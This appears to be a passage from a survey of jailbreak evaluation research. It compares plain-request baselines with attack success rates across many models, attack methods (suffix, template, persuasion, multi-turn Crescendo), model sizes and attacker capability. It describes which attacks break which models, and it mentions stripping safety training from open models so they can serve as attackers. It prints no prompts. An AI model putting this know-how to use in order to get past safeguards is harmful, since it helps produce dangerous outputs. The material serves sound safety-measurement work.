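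A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can estimate *p* without sampling many answers. Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* by adding up the probabilities of harmful openings. Their method follows the most likely token at each step, and a second one only if the first has less than 99% of the probability, so it examines at most 256 openings per request and can miss harmful ones that contain less likely tokens.

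The average probability of a harmful opening on a plain request is 21.1% for Mistral-7B and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. If every request had its model's average probability, ten random samples would produce at least one harmful opening for 91% of requests on Mistral and 2% on Llama. With the same average, Mistral's ten-sample figure could be as low as 21% if its harmful openings were concentrated on a few requests.

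Kapoor and colleagues also applied the measure to the 540 jailbreak prompts in their template test and compared it with how often each prompt succeeded, according to a different judge model. The rank correlation was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, and 0.72 and 0.73 for the Qwen models. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random.

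Those correlations compare the measure with the outcome on the same jailbreak prompt. They are good evidence that eight tokens are enough for a rough estimate of *p*, but not that *p* on a plain request predicts *p* when the request is inside a template. The only evidence on that is the earlier comparison of the four models, in which Mistral and the Qwen models changed order under the most damaging template.

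A harmful opening also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Kapoor and colleagues used the measure to guide an automated search for jailbreaks against Llama, and 58.3% of the searches found at least one that worked. When they also used the measure to choose which jailbreak to keep from each search, only 24.1% of those jailbreaks worked.

### Sampling each request more than once

Most baseline tests collect one answer per request, which can estimate the average failure rate but not how much the rate varies between requests. Even a second answer would help show this variation. A request that fails the first time fails again 1% of the time on Model A and half the time on Model B. In a test that sends each of 1,000 requests twice, about 12 would fail both times on Model B and probably none on Model A.

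A tester who can collect 10,000 answers could send 10,000 requests once each or 100 requests 100 times each. The first plan usually gives a more accurate average, but only the second shows whether the failures are concentrated in a few requests. Feng and colleagues found that forecasts don't need a very large set of requests. With 100 tries per request, cutting the set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.1, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

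The samples have to be drawn at random, not with greedy decoding. If failure rates are far below 1%, even 100 samples per request will produce no failures on many requests.

Repeated samples of plain requests still measure only how often plain requests fail, and an attack may change *p* by different amounts on different models. Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times to three leading models and compared the results with 500 altered versions. With altered versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the safest of the three, with an ASR of 24%, while the other two had rates of 56% and 68%. The published ratios imply that with plain requests the rates were about 7% for Gemini and 2.5% and 19% for the others. The model with the best plain score was therefore not the best under attack, though the model with the worst plain score was the worst. (The paper gives the 56% to GPT-4o and the 68% to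 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its other results suggest that these two labels are the wrong way round, but the pattern is the same either way.)

Repeated sampling is therefore a more informative baseline than single answers, but testers who want to forecast safety under attack should also sample under attack. Feng and colleagues made their accurate forecasts from 100 tries with the attack itself, and each forecast applied only to that attack. After 1,000 tries, as scored by one of their judges, an attack developed on a Llama model had succeeded on 99% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 72% with GPT-4.1 mini. A different attack had succeeded on 93% with Llama and 98% with GPT-4.1 mini, so the order of the two models still depended on the attack.

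## Fifty-nine small models against twelve test conditions

Finding out how common reversals are requires testing many models with many attacks under the same conditions. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the ASR of 59 open models under every attack tested. The models come from 15 families and have between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone or laptop. An earlier study of 13 small models, *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), found that most were easy to jailbreak and that some answered plain harmful requests.

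### How the test worked

Wang and colleagues sent each model 70 harmful requests, first unchanged and then with each of eleven jailbreaks. They count the plain requests as a twelfth attack, which affects some of their results. The models used greedy decoding. Their answers were labeled by a classifier from HarmBench, an older jailbreak benchmark. In earlier tests, its labels matched people's about 93% of the time.

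Some of the difference in results between attacks comes from unequal effort. One method put each request into five ready-made templates and averaged the results, while another rewrote the request over 20 rounds, using the model's replies.

The requests cover 14 categories, with five requests in each. Wang and colleagues drew the categories from developers' usage policies, so they include political lobbying and legal advice as well as fraud and malware. Across the twelve conditions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini gave violating answers to an average of 78% of the lobbying prompts and 28% of the prompts about illegal activity. Microsoft may never have trained it to refuse lobbying requests. If so, some of the answers counted as unsafe are ordinary behaviour for that model, with or without a jailbreak.

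### Models with better baselines fell further

Wang and colleagues divide the families into two groups. Group I contains Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and a small DeepSeek model. These families typically have a direct ASR below 30% and an average ASR below 40%. Group II contains nine families, including TinyLlama, SmolLM and StableLM, and their rates are typically above 50% on both measures. At this coarse level, models that refuse plain harmful requests are also safer under attack.

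Not every model fits its group. The two MobiLlama models in Group II answered 53% and 64% of plain requests, but their average ASRs were only 32% and 39%. One Qwen model in Group I had a direct ASR of 53%.

The published averages also make the link look stronger than it is, because they include direct ASR as one of the twelve conditions. Across all 59 models, direct ASR has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the published average and 0.52 with the average of the eleven jailbreaks. The next table uses the eleven-jailbreak average.

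| Direct ASR | Number of models | Mean direct ASR (%) | Mean ASR over eleven jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 27 | 17 | 39 |
| 30% to 50% | 10 | 42 | 46 |
| Over 50% | 22 | 64 | 51 |

All 27 models in the first row became less safe under attack, while 18 of the 22 in the last row became safer. The models with the smallest drops mostly had poor baselines, as Mistral-7B did in the test by Niloy and Rahaman.

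The correlation between baseline safety and the drop is 0.88, calculated from the published rates of 55 models. This isn't strong evidence that models with better baselines degrade more, because the correlation comes mainly from a difference in spread. Scores under attack varied much less between models than baseline scores did, and the formula for mathematical coupling gives 0.90 for such data even if the two scores are unrelated. Among these models, each extra point of direct ASR is associated with about a quarter of a point more ASR under attack.

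Among the 27 models with the best baselines, the correlation between direct ASR and average attacked ASR is 0.02. Their direct ASRs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, not much more than the 4.5-point standard error of a test with 70 requests. A larger test might find a relationship within this group. In these results, the coarse link comes from the difference between models that usually refuse plain requests and models that usually don't.

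### Which attacks the baseline predicts

Two of Google's models show how much an average can leave out. Gemma-2B, from the first generation of Gemma, and Gemma-2-2B, from the second, are about the same size and differ by only two answers on the 70 plain requests.

| Test | Gemma-2B ASR (%) | Gemma-2-2B ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 14 | 11 |
| AutoDAN (altered templates) | 7 | 86 |
| SimpleAdaptive (template plus suffix) | 13 | 83 |
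| Handwritten templates | 1 | 38 |
| PEZ (suffix) | 44 | 15 |
| GBDA (suffix) | 45 | 19 |
| GCG (suffix) | 44 | 46 |
| Crescendo (conversation) | 44 | 43 |
| Average of all eleven jailbreaks | 34 | 41 |

The newer model is far weaker against AutoDAN and far stronger against PEZ. The two are almost equal against GCG and Crescendo. Their averages differ by only 7 points, so a tester who looked only at those would conclude that the models are about equally robust.

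The published table has enough data to calculate how well direct ASR predicts the models' ranking under each attack. The means below cover 55 models, and the rank correlations cover 55 or 56. The mean direct ASR was 38%.

| Attack | How it works | Mean ASR (%) | Rank correlation with direct ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Suffix | 39 | 0.76 |
| UAT | Suffix | 43 | 0.76 |
| GBDA | Suffix | 43 | 0.68 |
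| AutoPrompt | Suffix | 44 | 0.66 |
| HumanJailbreaks | Handwritten templates | 31 | 0.52 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by another model | 67 | 0.50 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 38 | 0.41 |
| GCG | Suffix | 52 | 0.38 |
| AutoDAN | Templates altered by a search | 41 | −0.25 |
| SimpleAdaptive | Template plus a suffix | 49 | −0.30 |
| Crescendo | Conversation that escalates gradually | 39 | −0.36 |

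For four of the suffix attacks, a test of plain requests ranks the models fairly well. For the last three attacks, models that do better on plain requests tend to be less safe. With 56 independent models, a correlation beyond about 0.26 in either direction would be unlikely by chance. AutoDAN's correlation falls just short of that, and the evidence for the other two attacks is weaker than it looks because many of the models are closely related.

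Averaging across attacks makes the contrast clearer. Direct ASR has a linear correlation of 0.75 with a model's average ASR under the five suffix attacks and 0.02 with its average under the other six. The two averages correlate at only 0.21, so resistance to suffixes is a weak predictor of resistance to attacks in ordinary language.

The two kinds of attack probably depend on different properties of a model. A template, a persuasive argument or a conversation adds a situation and instructions, so a model that follows long instructions well is more likely to do what the attacker wants. A random-looking suffix adds no instructions and leaves the harmful request undisguised. It pushes the model towards agreement, which should be easiest when refusal is already weak, and a model with weak refusal also fails on plain harmful requests.

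PEZ fits this explanation because its mean ASR was only about a point higher than for the plain requests. GCG searches more thoroughly. It succeeded more often, and its ASR followed the baseline less closely. Perhaps a stronger search can overcome firm refusals as well as weak ones.

Gemma-2B is an exception, because it refused most plain requests but failed often under every suffix attack. Its refusals may have depended on the request being unaltered. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma-2B was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the more resistant Gemma-2-2B on only 2 trillion. Their suggestion that models trained on more text are less easily confused by strings of random characters therefore can't explain why Gemma-2-2B was more resistant.

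These results may also help explain why the Munich study, which relied mainly on suffixes, found such a close match between direct and attacked ASR.

Splitting the variance shows the size of the model-by-attack interaction. The table uses the published rates of 55 models under the eleven jailbreaks and excludes the plain requests.

| Attacks included | Attack share (%) | Model share (%) | Interaction share (%) |
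|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| Five suffix attacks | 5 | 73 | 21 |
| The other six | 28 | 32 | 40 |

Particular pairings of model and attack account for 52% of the variation. Random error from using only 70 requests could explain at most about 7 of those 52 percentage points. In the much smaller study by Niloy and Rahaman, such pairings accounted for only 14%. If Wang and colleagues had used only suffix attacks, their results would have suggested that robustness is mostly a property of the model.

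### Models too weak to follow the attack

Some models became safer under attack. MobiLlama-0.5B answered 53% of plain harmful requests, but its ASR was 2% with handwritten templates, 1% with Crescendo and zero with AutoDAN. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models can't follow a complicated prompt and so produce something irrelevant, in which case they probably hadn't learned to recognise jailbreaks.

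To check this, another judge model scored how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal, from 1 to 3. The families that best resisted complicated attacks had the lowest scores, and their scores fell the most between plain requests and jailbreaks.

A refusal might also get a low relevance score, so low scores don't prove that the models were confused. But confusion is more likely, since these models seldom refuse even when the harm is obvious. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks, as Wei and colleagues did, would test this more directly. If a model can't answer those either, its low ASR doesn't show that it is safe.

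ASR is therefore the product of the probability that the model follows the attack and the probability that it complies once it has followed it. A model that follows 10% of attack prompts and complies with 90% of those has an ASR of 9%. A model that follows 95% and complies with half of those has an ASR of about 48%. The first model looks much safer, although it complies far more often with the harmful requests it understands.

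Translation provides further evidence. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat, which officially supports only English, answered 76% of the harmful requests in English, 59% in Italian, 3% in Bengali and none in Swahili. The Swahili result is probably due to the model being unable to produce a coherent answer, since its developers are unlikely to have trained it to refuse in Swahili. Gemma-2B, which also officially supports only English, had an ASR of 14% in English, 29% in Arabic and 3% in Swahili. It seems good enough at Arabic to answer but not to refuse as reliably as in English. An attack may therefore work best on a model that only partly understands it, and a model that doesn't understand it at all can look the safest.

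The length of text a model can handle may also matter. Of two versions of Phi-3-mini, one accepts about 4,000 tokens and the other about 128,000. The version with the longer limit had ASRs 11 to 16 points higher under the three attacks that use long prompts or conversations. On plain requests, it gave only two more harmful answers out of 70.

Incapacity may also explain some of the negative drops in the MLCommons tests. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would stay safe if its developer made it more capable, but a model that is safe only because jailbreaks confuse it might not. The three SmolLM2 models refused plain requests at similar rates, but the larger ones were much easier to jailbreak with AutoDAN. From smallest to largest, their ASRs were 47%, 53% and 44% on plain requests and 0%, 34% and 61% under AutoDAN.

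Weak models also give less useful harmful answers. Wang and colleagues found that many Group II models repeat themselves when they comply, and the repetition rate averaged 86% in Dolly's successful jailbreaks. TinyLlama answered one request with variations of the same generic phrase. Counting only detailed, usable answers would probably lower Group II's direct ASRs and narrow the gap between the groups.

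### Size, training text and capability

Wang and colleagues also correlated each attack's success with model size, amount of training text, and score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives rank correlations. A positive value means that the attack succeeds more often on models that are larger, were trained on more text, or score higher on MMLU.

| | Plain requests | PEZ | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Published average |
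|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Training tokens | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| MMLU score | −0.71 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 | −0.33 |

Some attacks work better on larger models and others work slightly worse, so size hardly seems to matter when the results are averaged. The average also includes the plain requests, so the correlation between size and the average for the eleven jailbreaks alone is probably a little above 0.11.

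Models trained on more text are better at refusing plain harmful requests, but no better at resisting Crescendo. Wang and colleagues think models that have seen more text are harder to confuse. Alternatively, developers who can afford more training text may also spend more on safety training.

Capability may explain why models with better baselines did worse under three of the attacks. More capable models refuse plain requests more often and follow complicated attacks better. If capability were the only connection between two measures, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For Crescendo the product is −0.71 × 0.54, or −0.38, and the actual correlation with direct ASR is −0.36. For AutoDAN the predicted and actual correlations are both −0.25, and for SimpleAdaptive they are −0.39 and −0.30.

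This calculation is rough, because some models have no published MMLU score and one test is an incomplete measure of capability. But it suggests that the negative correlations don't mean refusal training makes models easier to jailbreak. Among models of equal capability, the baseline might barely predict resistance to these three attacks. For PEZ, the product is 0.42 and the actual correlation is 0.76, so results on plain requests seem to help predict resistance to suffix attacks beyond what capability explains.

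The same pattern appears within one model family. StableLM-2-12B-Chat, which Wang and colleagues tested as a larger reference model, had a direct ASR of 19%, compared with 76% for the 1.6B version. Their averages over the eleven jailbreaks were 54% and 67%. The larger model was safer on both measures, but its safety fell by 36 points under attack, while the smaller model's rose by 8. The two models may differ in more than size, so studies that change only size are better evidence of its effect.

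### Pairs with and without preference training

Some developers release a model after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Comparing the two versions controls for many of the differences between model families. The table shows three such pairs, with attacked ASR averaged over the eleven jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Direct ASR (%) | Attacked ASR (%) | Drop in safety (points) |
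|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | Fine-tuning only | 18.6 | 43.8 | 25.2 |
| MiniCPM-2B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 16.2 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | Fine-tuning only | 61.4 | 52.6 | −8.8 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 60.0 | 62.9 | 2.9 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | Fine-tuning only | 41.4 | 57.0 | 15.6 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 51.4 | 63.7 | 12.3 |

The MiniCPM version with DPO is less safe both with and without attacks, but attacks lower its safety by 9 points less. The drop is also smaller on the log-odds scale, at 0.66 compared with 1.23, so the choice of scale doesn't change the conclusion.

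The difference between the MiniCPM versions depends on the attack. DPO raised the ASR by 37 points under GCG and 27 on plain requests, but by only 4 under AutoDAN, which already succeeded 79% of the time. Refusal became weaker where the harm was obvious, but Crescendo, which introduces the harmful goal gradually, succeeded on 47% of requests with both versions.

The baseline fails more clearly as a predictor for the first H2O-Danube pair. The two versions differ by one answer out of 70 on plain requests, but by about 10 points under attack. Under SimpleAdaptive, the ASR rose from 39% to 70% after DPO. A developer who repeated only the plain-request test after DPO would have seen no loss of safety.

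The Olmo 3 model became slightly safer when its preference training was aimed at safety, so DPO doesn't always make models less safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models' preference data focused on general helpfulness and had too few examples of refusal. They noticed that models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. The developers haven't disclosed enough about how they trained the models to test this explanation.

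Training that does target safety can still leave gaps. Shi, Wang and colleagues write in *EASE* that teaching small models simply to refuse malicious requests gives them little robust protection against jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues instead trained three Group II models on jailbreaks generated with SimpleAdaptive. The models' average ASR over the twelve conditions fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive no longer succeeded at all, and most of the suffix attacks almost never did. But PAIR still succeeded on 21% of requests, and Crescendo worked nearly as well as it had before the training, when its ASR on these models averaged 43%.

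## What model size and capability do to robustness

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether larger or more capable models withstand jailbreaks better. Their results differ, mainly because the effect of size depends on how developers trained the models and on who attacks them. If the link were consistent, a buyer could estimate robustness from a parameter count or a general-knowledge score, without any safety test.

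### Early tests of size

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models say harmful things (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions. The plain version had one example conversation in its prompt, and the prompted version had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third version used rejection sampling, which means it generated 16 answers and showed the crowdworker the two that a separate preference model scored as least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that the preference model scores highly.

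The workers carried out 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. They rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored how harmless the answers were. The preference model's scores showed that the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, but showed no trend for the other three versions. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four versions.

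RLHF had trained the models to raise the preference model's score, so that score is not a neutral measure here. The larger RLHF models were also trained with larger preference models, so their own size was not the only difference between them. But the workers' ratings were noisy enough that they could have hidden a real trend. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of the attacks, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

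Rejection sampling produced the most resistant models at every size, though RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

The study also gives an early example of a baseline test failing to predict safety under attack. In Anthropic's previous work, the 14 examples had made models less toxic on a fixed set of prompts, especially at 52 billion parameters. Against human attackers, the prompted models were no safer than the plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the workers' conversations. The fixed test measured toxic text rather than refusals, so it is only a rough measure of baseline safety.

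Two years later, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 33 models and defences using 18 methods, one of which was the plain request. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. Under the suffix attack GCG, the attack success rate was 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% for the 13-billion one. It was 5.9% for another 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained specifically to resist GCG.

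Four of the model families in HarmBench came only in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, a narrow range for detecting an effect of size. The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. For most requests, the judge counted any clear attempt to comply, even if the resulting code was wrong. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the model had to produce the actual text, and the largest models had higher attack success rates on these requests. Mazeika and colleagues think the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text. A stricter judge could therefore make larger models look less safe on other requests too.

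HarmBench reports that Mistral 7B, SOLAR 10.7B and OpenChat 3.5 all refused plain requests for egregious behaviour, even though their developers took no specific safety measures in training. A model can therefore do well on a test containing only the most blatant requests without any safety training that might help against jailbreaks.

### Size before and after adversarial training

Both studies tested only two or three sizes per family, too few to trace how robustness changes with size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of research models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They turned these into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

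In six of the seven tasks, the models had to classify text. They had to detect spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and identify the longer of two words. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. All three attacks added a suffix to the input. One tried random tokens, and the others were GCG and BEAST.

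Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference to Pythia's robustness on word length. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam.

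Robustness rose more regularly with size in the chat models that had to refuse harmful requests, where each larger model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had received safety training. Baseline safety also rose with size, from 55.6% for the smallest model to 98.1% for the largest. So within this family, the model with the highest baseline safety was also the most robust under GCG, and the model with the lowest was the least robust.

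Howe and colleagues attacked only the requests that a model had refused in plain form, so this agreement doesn't come from counting the same failures twice. Their ASR is conditional on that initial refusal. If *S* is baseline safety and *c* is the share of refused requests that the model answers under attack, attacked safety is *S*(1 − *c*) and the drop is *S* × *c*, assuming that the model still answers every request it answered before the attack.

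A conditional rate can rank models differently from the drop in safety. Suppose GCG broke 40% of refused requests on both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model. The smallest would lose 22 points of safety and the largest 39, because the largest refused more requests before the attack. The drops would be equal only if the attack broke refusals 1.76 times as often on the smallest model. A larger model can therefore keep a larger share of its refusals and still have a larger safety drop.

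Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, attacking the classifiers and training them to answer correctly anyway. In each round they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attack over successive rounds. Five rounds cut GCG's success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

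Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. The compute needed to train on one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so it is about 1,500 times as high for the largest Pythia classifier as for the smallest. Larger models needed fewer examples, but not nearly few enough to offset this. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it as training continued, but it didn't grow.

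The training carried over to some attacks better than others. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, which is weaker. When Howe and colleagues moved the adversarial text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect any model. Training against random tokens helped the small models a little against GCG and the large ones even less. So even within suffix-type attacks, training can reduce how much a model degrades under one version and still leave it degrading badly under another.

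### Attack and defence costs

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted how much computing an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against how much the defender had spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic. A straight line with slope *s* on such a graph means that the attacker's cost *A* grows as a power of the defender's cost *D*:

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

If a defender doubles its compute, an attacker needs twice as much compute as before to keep the same success rate when the slope is 1, but only 1.41 times as much when the slope is 0.5. All the slopes in the study were below 1, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute.

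A slope below 1 describes how fast the compute requirements grow, not how large they are, so an attack can still take a lot of compute. The defender's figure covers training, which happens once, while the attacker's figure covers a single input. An attacker who wants many harmful answers has to repeat the attack, unless one suffix works on many requests.

Larger models shifted the balance between attack and defence in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues say that, if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The shift is partly because every attack in the study had to run the target model many times, and larger models take more compute to run. An attacker who finds a suffix on a small model and uses it on a large one avoids that extra compute.

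These results may not carry over to chat models. The adversarial training involved only classifiers, which choose between two labels, while a chat model can partly comply or give a misleading answer. The attacks were also all suffixes, but the attacks that Wang and colleagues found to work better on larger chat models were templates and conversations.

### The attacker's capability

Most jailbreak studies test the same attacks on different models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker as well. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would write jailbreaks, then used them to attack 29 targets, which were the same 22 models with their safety training intact and seven closed models. This produced more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

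The attackers used four published methods: PAIR, PAP, Crescendo and TAP. TAP works like PAIR but keeps refining only its best prompts. Each attacker had about 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The attack success rate (ASR) for each attacker-target pair is the share of requests the target complied with at least once under that pair's most successful method.

All the targets had the same system prompt, written to make Llama 2 behave safely, and with it they seldom answered plain harmful requests. Their baselines were therefore all fairly good, but their ASRs under attack ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. When one system prompt can bring most models close to a perfect baseline, the baseline is of little use for predicting which of them will resist an attack.

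Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning on which guessing scores about 0.11. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with this score. Success was more closely related to scores on the psychology, philosophy and health questions than to scores on the science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion.

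For each target, they then fitted a curve relating ASR to the gap in capability between attacker and target:

logit(ASR) = *k* × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*

Here *a* and *t* are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, and logit means log-odds. The slope *k* is how quickly success rises with the attacker's advantage, and *b* sets the success rate when the attacker and target have equal scores. ASR plotted against the gap is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between.

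For Llama-3.1-8B, *k* is 1.45, *b* is −0.43 and the MMLU-Pro score is 0.41, which has a logit of −0.36. A weak attacker, Vicuna-7B, scores 0.21, with a logit of −1.32. The gap, the attacker's logit minus the target's, is −0.96, so the log-odds of success are 1.45 × (−0.96) − 0.43 = −1.82, which is a 14% chance. A strong attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scores 0.62, with a logit of 0.49. The gap is 0.85 and the log-odds are 0.81, which is a 69% chance.

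The target and its baseline are the same in both cases, so the safety drop is 55 points larger when the strong model attacks. A developer who reports how many points Llama-3.1-8B loses under PAIR therefore leaves out something important if the report doesn't name the model that wrote the attacks.

Panfilov and colleagues also placed plain requests on the curve, treating them as the work of a dummy attacker with the capability of random guessing. The fitted curve for Llama-3.1-8B gives a direct ASR of about 5%. This one point isn't enough to predict the rest of a target's curve, because *k* ranges from 0.92 to 2.31 across targets. Two targets with the same score for plain requests can therefore have very different ASRs when a strong model attacks.

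The next table applies the same calculation to nine targets, using the published *k* and *b* for each.

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Fitted ASR, weak attacker (%) | Fitted ASR, strong attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.16 | 84 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 59 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 27 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 5 | 34 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.58 | 10 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 14 | 69 |
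| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 | 22 | 85 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.26 | 2 | 10 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.27 | 32 | 89 |

Larger Qwen2.5 models resist the weak attacker, Vicuna-7B, much better than smaller ones do, but they resist the strong attacker hardly any better. Testing with Vicuna-7B alone would suggest that scale makes these models much safer. In both Llama pairs, the larger model is easier to break regardless of the attacker. The gap is largest between the first Llama 3 releases, perhaps because the 8B model had some adversarial training, as Panfilov and colleagues suspect.

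Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B are the most informative pair because what separates them is the training that came after pretraining. Vicuna's developers made it by further training a Llama 2 base model, so the two have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. Their MMLU-Pro scores are also almost the same, but the strong attacker breaks 10% of requests on Llama-2-13B and 89% on Vicuna-13B. The curve fits Llama-2-13B badly, so its exact figure is doubtful, but an error in the fit is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

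The fitted values are smoother than the data behind them. Each observed ASR comes from only 50 requests, and the published parameters use the better of two attack methods for each pair. TAP was the most successful method overall, but PAP and Crescendo did better on the more robust targets, another model-by-attack interaction. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated the PAIR tests on more clearly dangerous requests, every attacker succeeded more often, and more capable attackers still did better.

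### Whether more capable targets are safer

Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are harder targets. They compared the highest ASR any attacker reached on each target with the target's MMLU-Pro score. As the score rose, the ASR fell slowly until the target was about as capable as the strongest attacker, then quickly. The curve explained 83% of the variation after they excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than expected from their scores.

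That finding depends heavily on the closed models. Almost every target more capable than the strongest attacker was closed, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may spend more on safety training than developers of open models do. If so, capability and safety spending would rise together, and their effects couldn't be separated with this data. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models without letting them reason step by step but took the closed models' scores from outside sources.

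In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn that developers can present a gain in general ability as progress on safety, and they offer a way to check how closely a safety measure follows capability. They collected several dozen models' scores on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They scaled each test to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its value on this combination, which captured 71% of the variation in chat models' scores.

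The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between this score and results on a safety test, scored so that higher is safer. A negative value means that more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers have used to measure alignment, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7%.

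Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreaks resembling human attempts succeed less often on more capable models. The curves fitted to the open models allow a similar check with a weak and a strong attacker. The next table gives the rank correlation between a target's MMLU-Pro score and its safety under attack (100% minus the fitted ASR).

| Open targets included | Weak attacker, Vicuna-7B (%) | Strong attacker, Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
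|---|---|---|
| 18, without the four early Llama models | 52 | 18 |
| All 22 | 13 | −9 |

With so few models, chance could easily produce any of these figures except the 52%. By the 40% rule, robustness would count as largely a matter of capability if Vicuna-7B attacked 18 of these models, but not if Qwen2.5-72B attacked them or if the four early Llama models were included. MMLU-Pro is a single test, not the combined score that Ren and colleagues recommend, but these open models give little support to the idea that capability alone makes a model hard to jailbreak.

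Safety on plain requests seems to follow capability more closely than safety under attack does. For the small models studied by Wang and colleagues, the MMLU results described earlier imply a capabilities correlation of 71% for safety on plain requests and about −54% for safety under Crescendo. If a developer releases a larger model that refuses more plain harmful requests, the gain may therefore mostly reflect greater ability. Baseline refusal can still be useful to the people who rely on it, since a model that understands a request better may also be better at recognising harm, but the gain is weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better.

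Very weak targets may be unable to follow an attack at all, and Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the most capable models refuse more consistently. If both effects are real, ASR would be highest for models of middling capability, and a study could find that capability increases robustness, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on which models it covers.

### Forecasts for stronger attackers and targets

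Because of the capability gap, a model's safety drop can also grow after release, even if the model itself doesn't change. When a developer publishes a more capable open model, anyone can remove its safety training and use it to attack older systems. Replacing the weak attacker with the strong one raised the fitted ASR on Qwen2.5-72B from 27% to 94%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest their deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. The baseline would not reflect the increased risk, because plain requests are the same whoever sends them.

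The forecast for human attackers shows the opposite trend, with their success rate falling as models improve. It represents a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and assumes that this score stays fixed. With the overall values of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, a person would succeed on 31% of requests against a model with the same score and 11% against one that scores 0.95.

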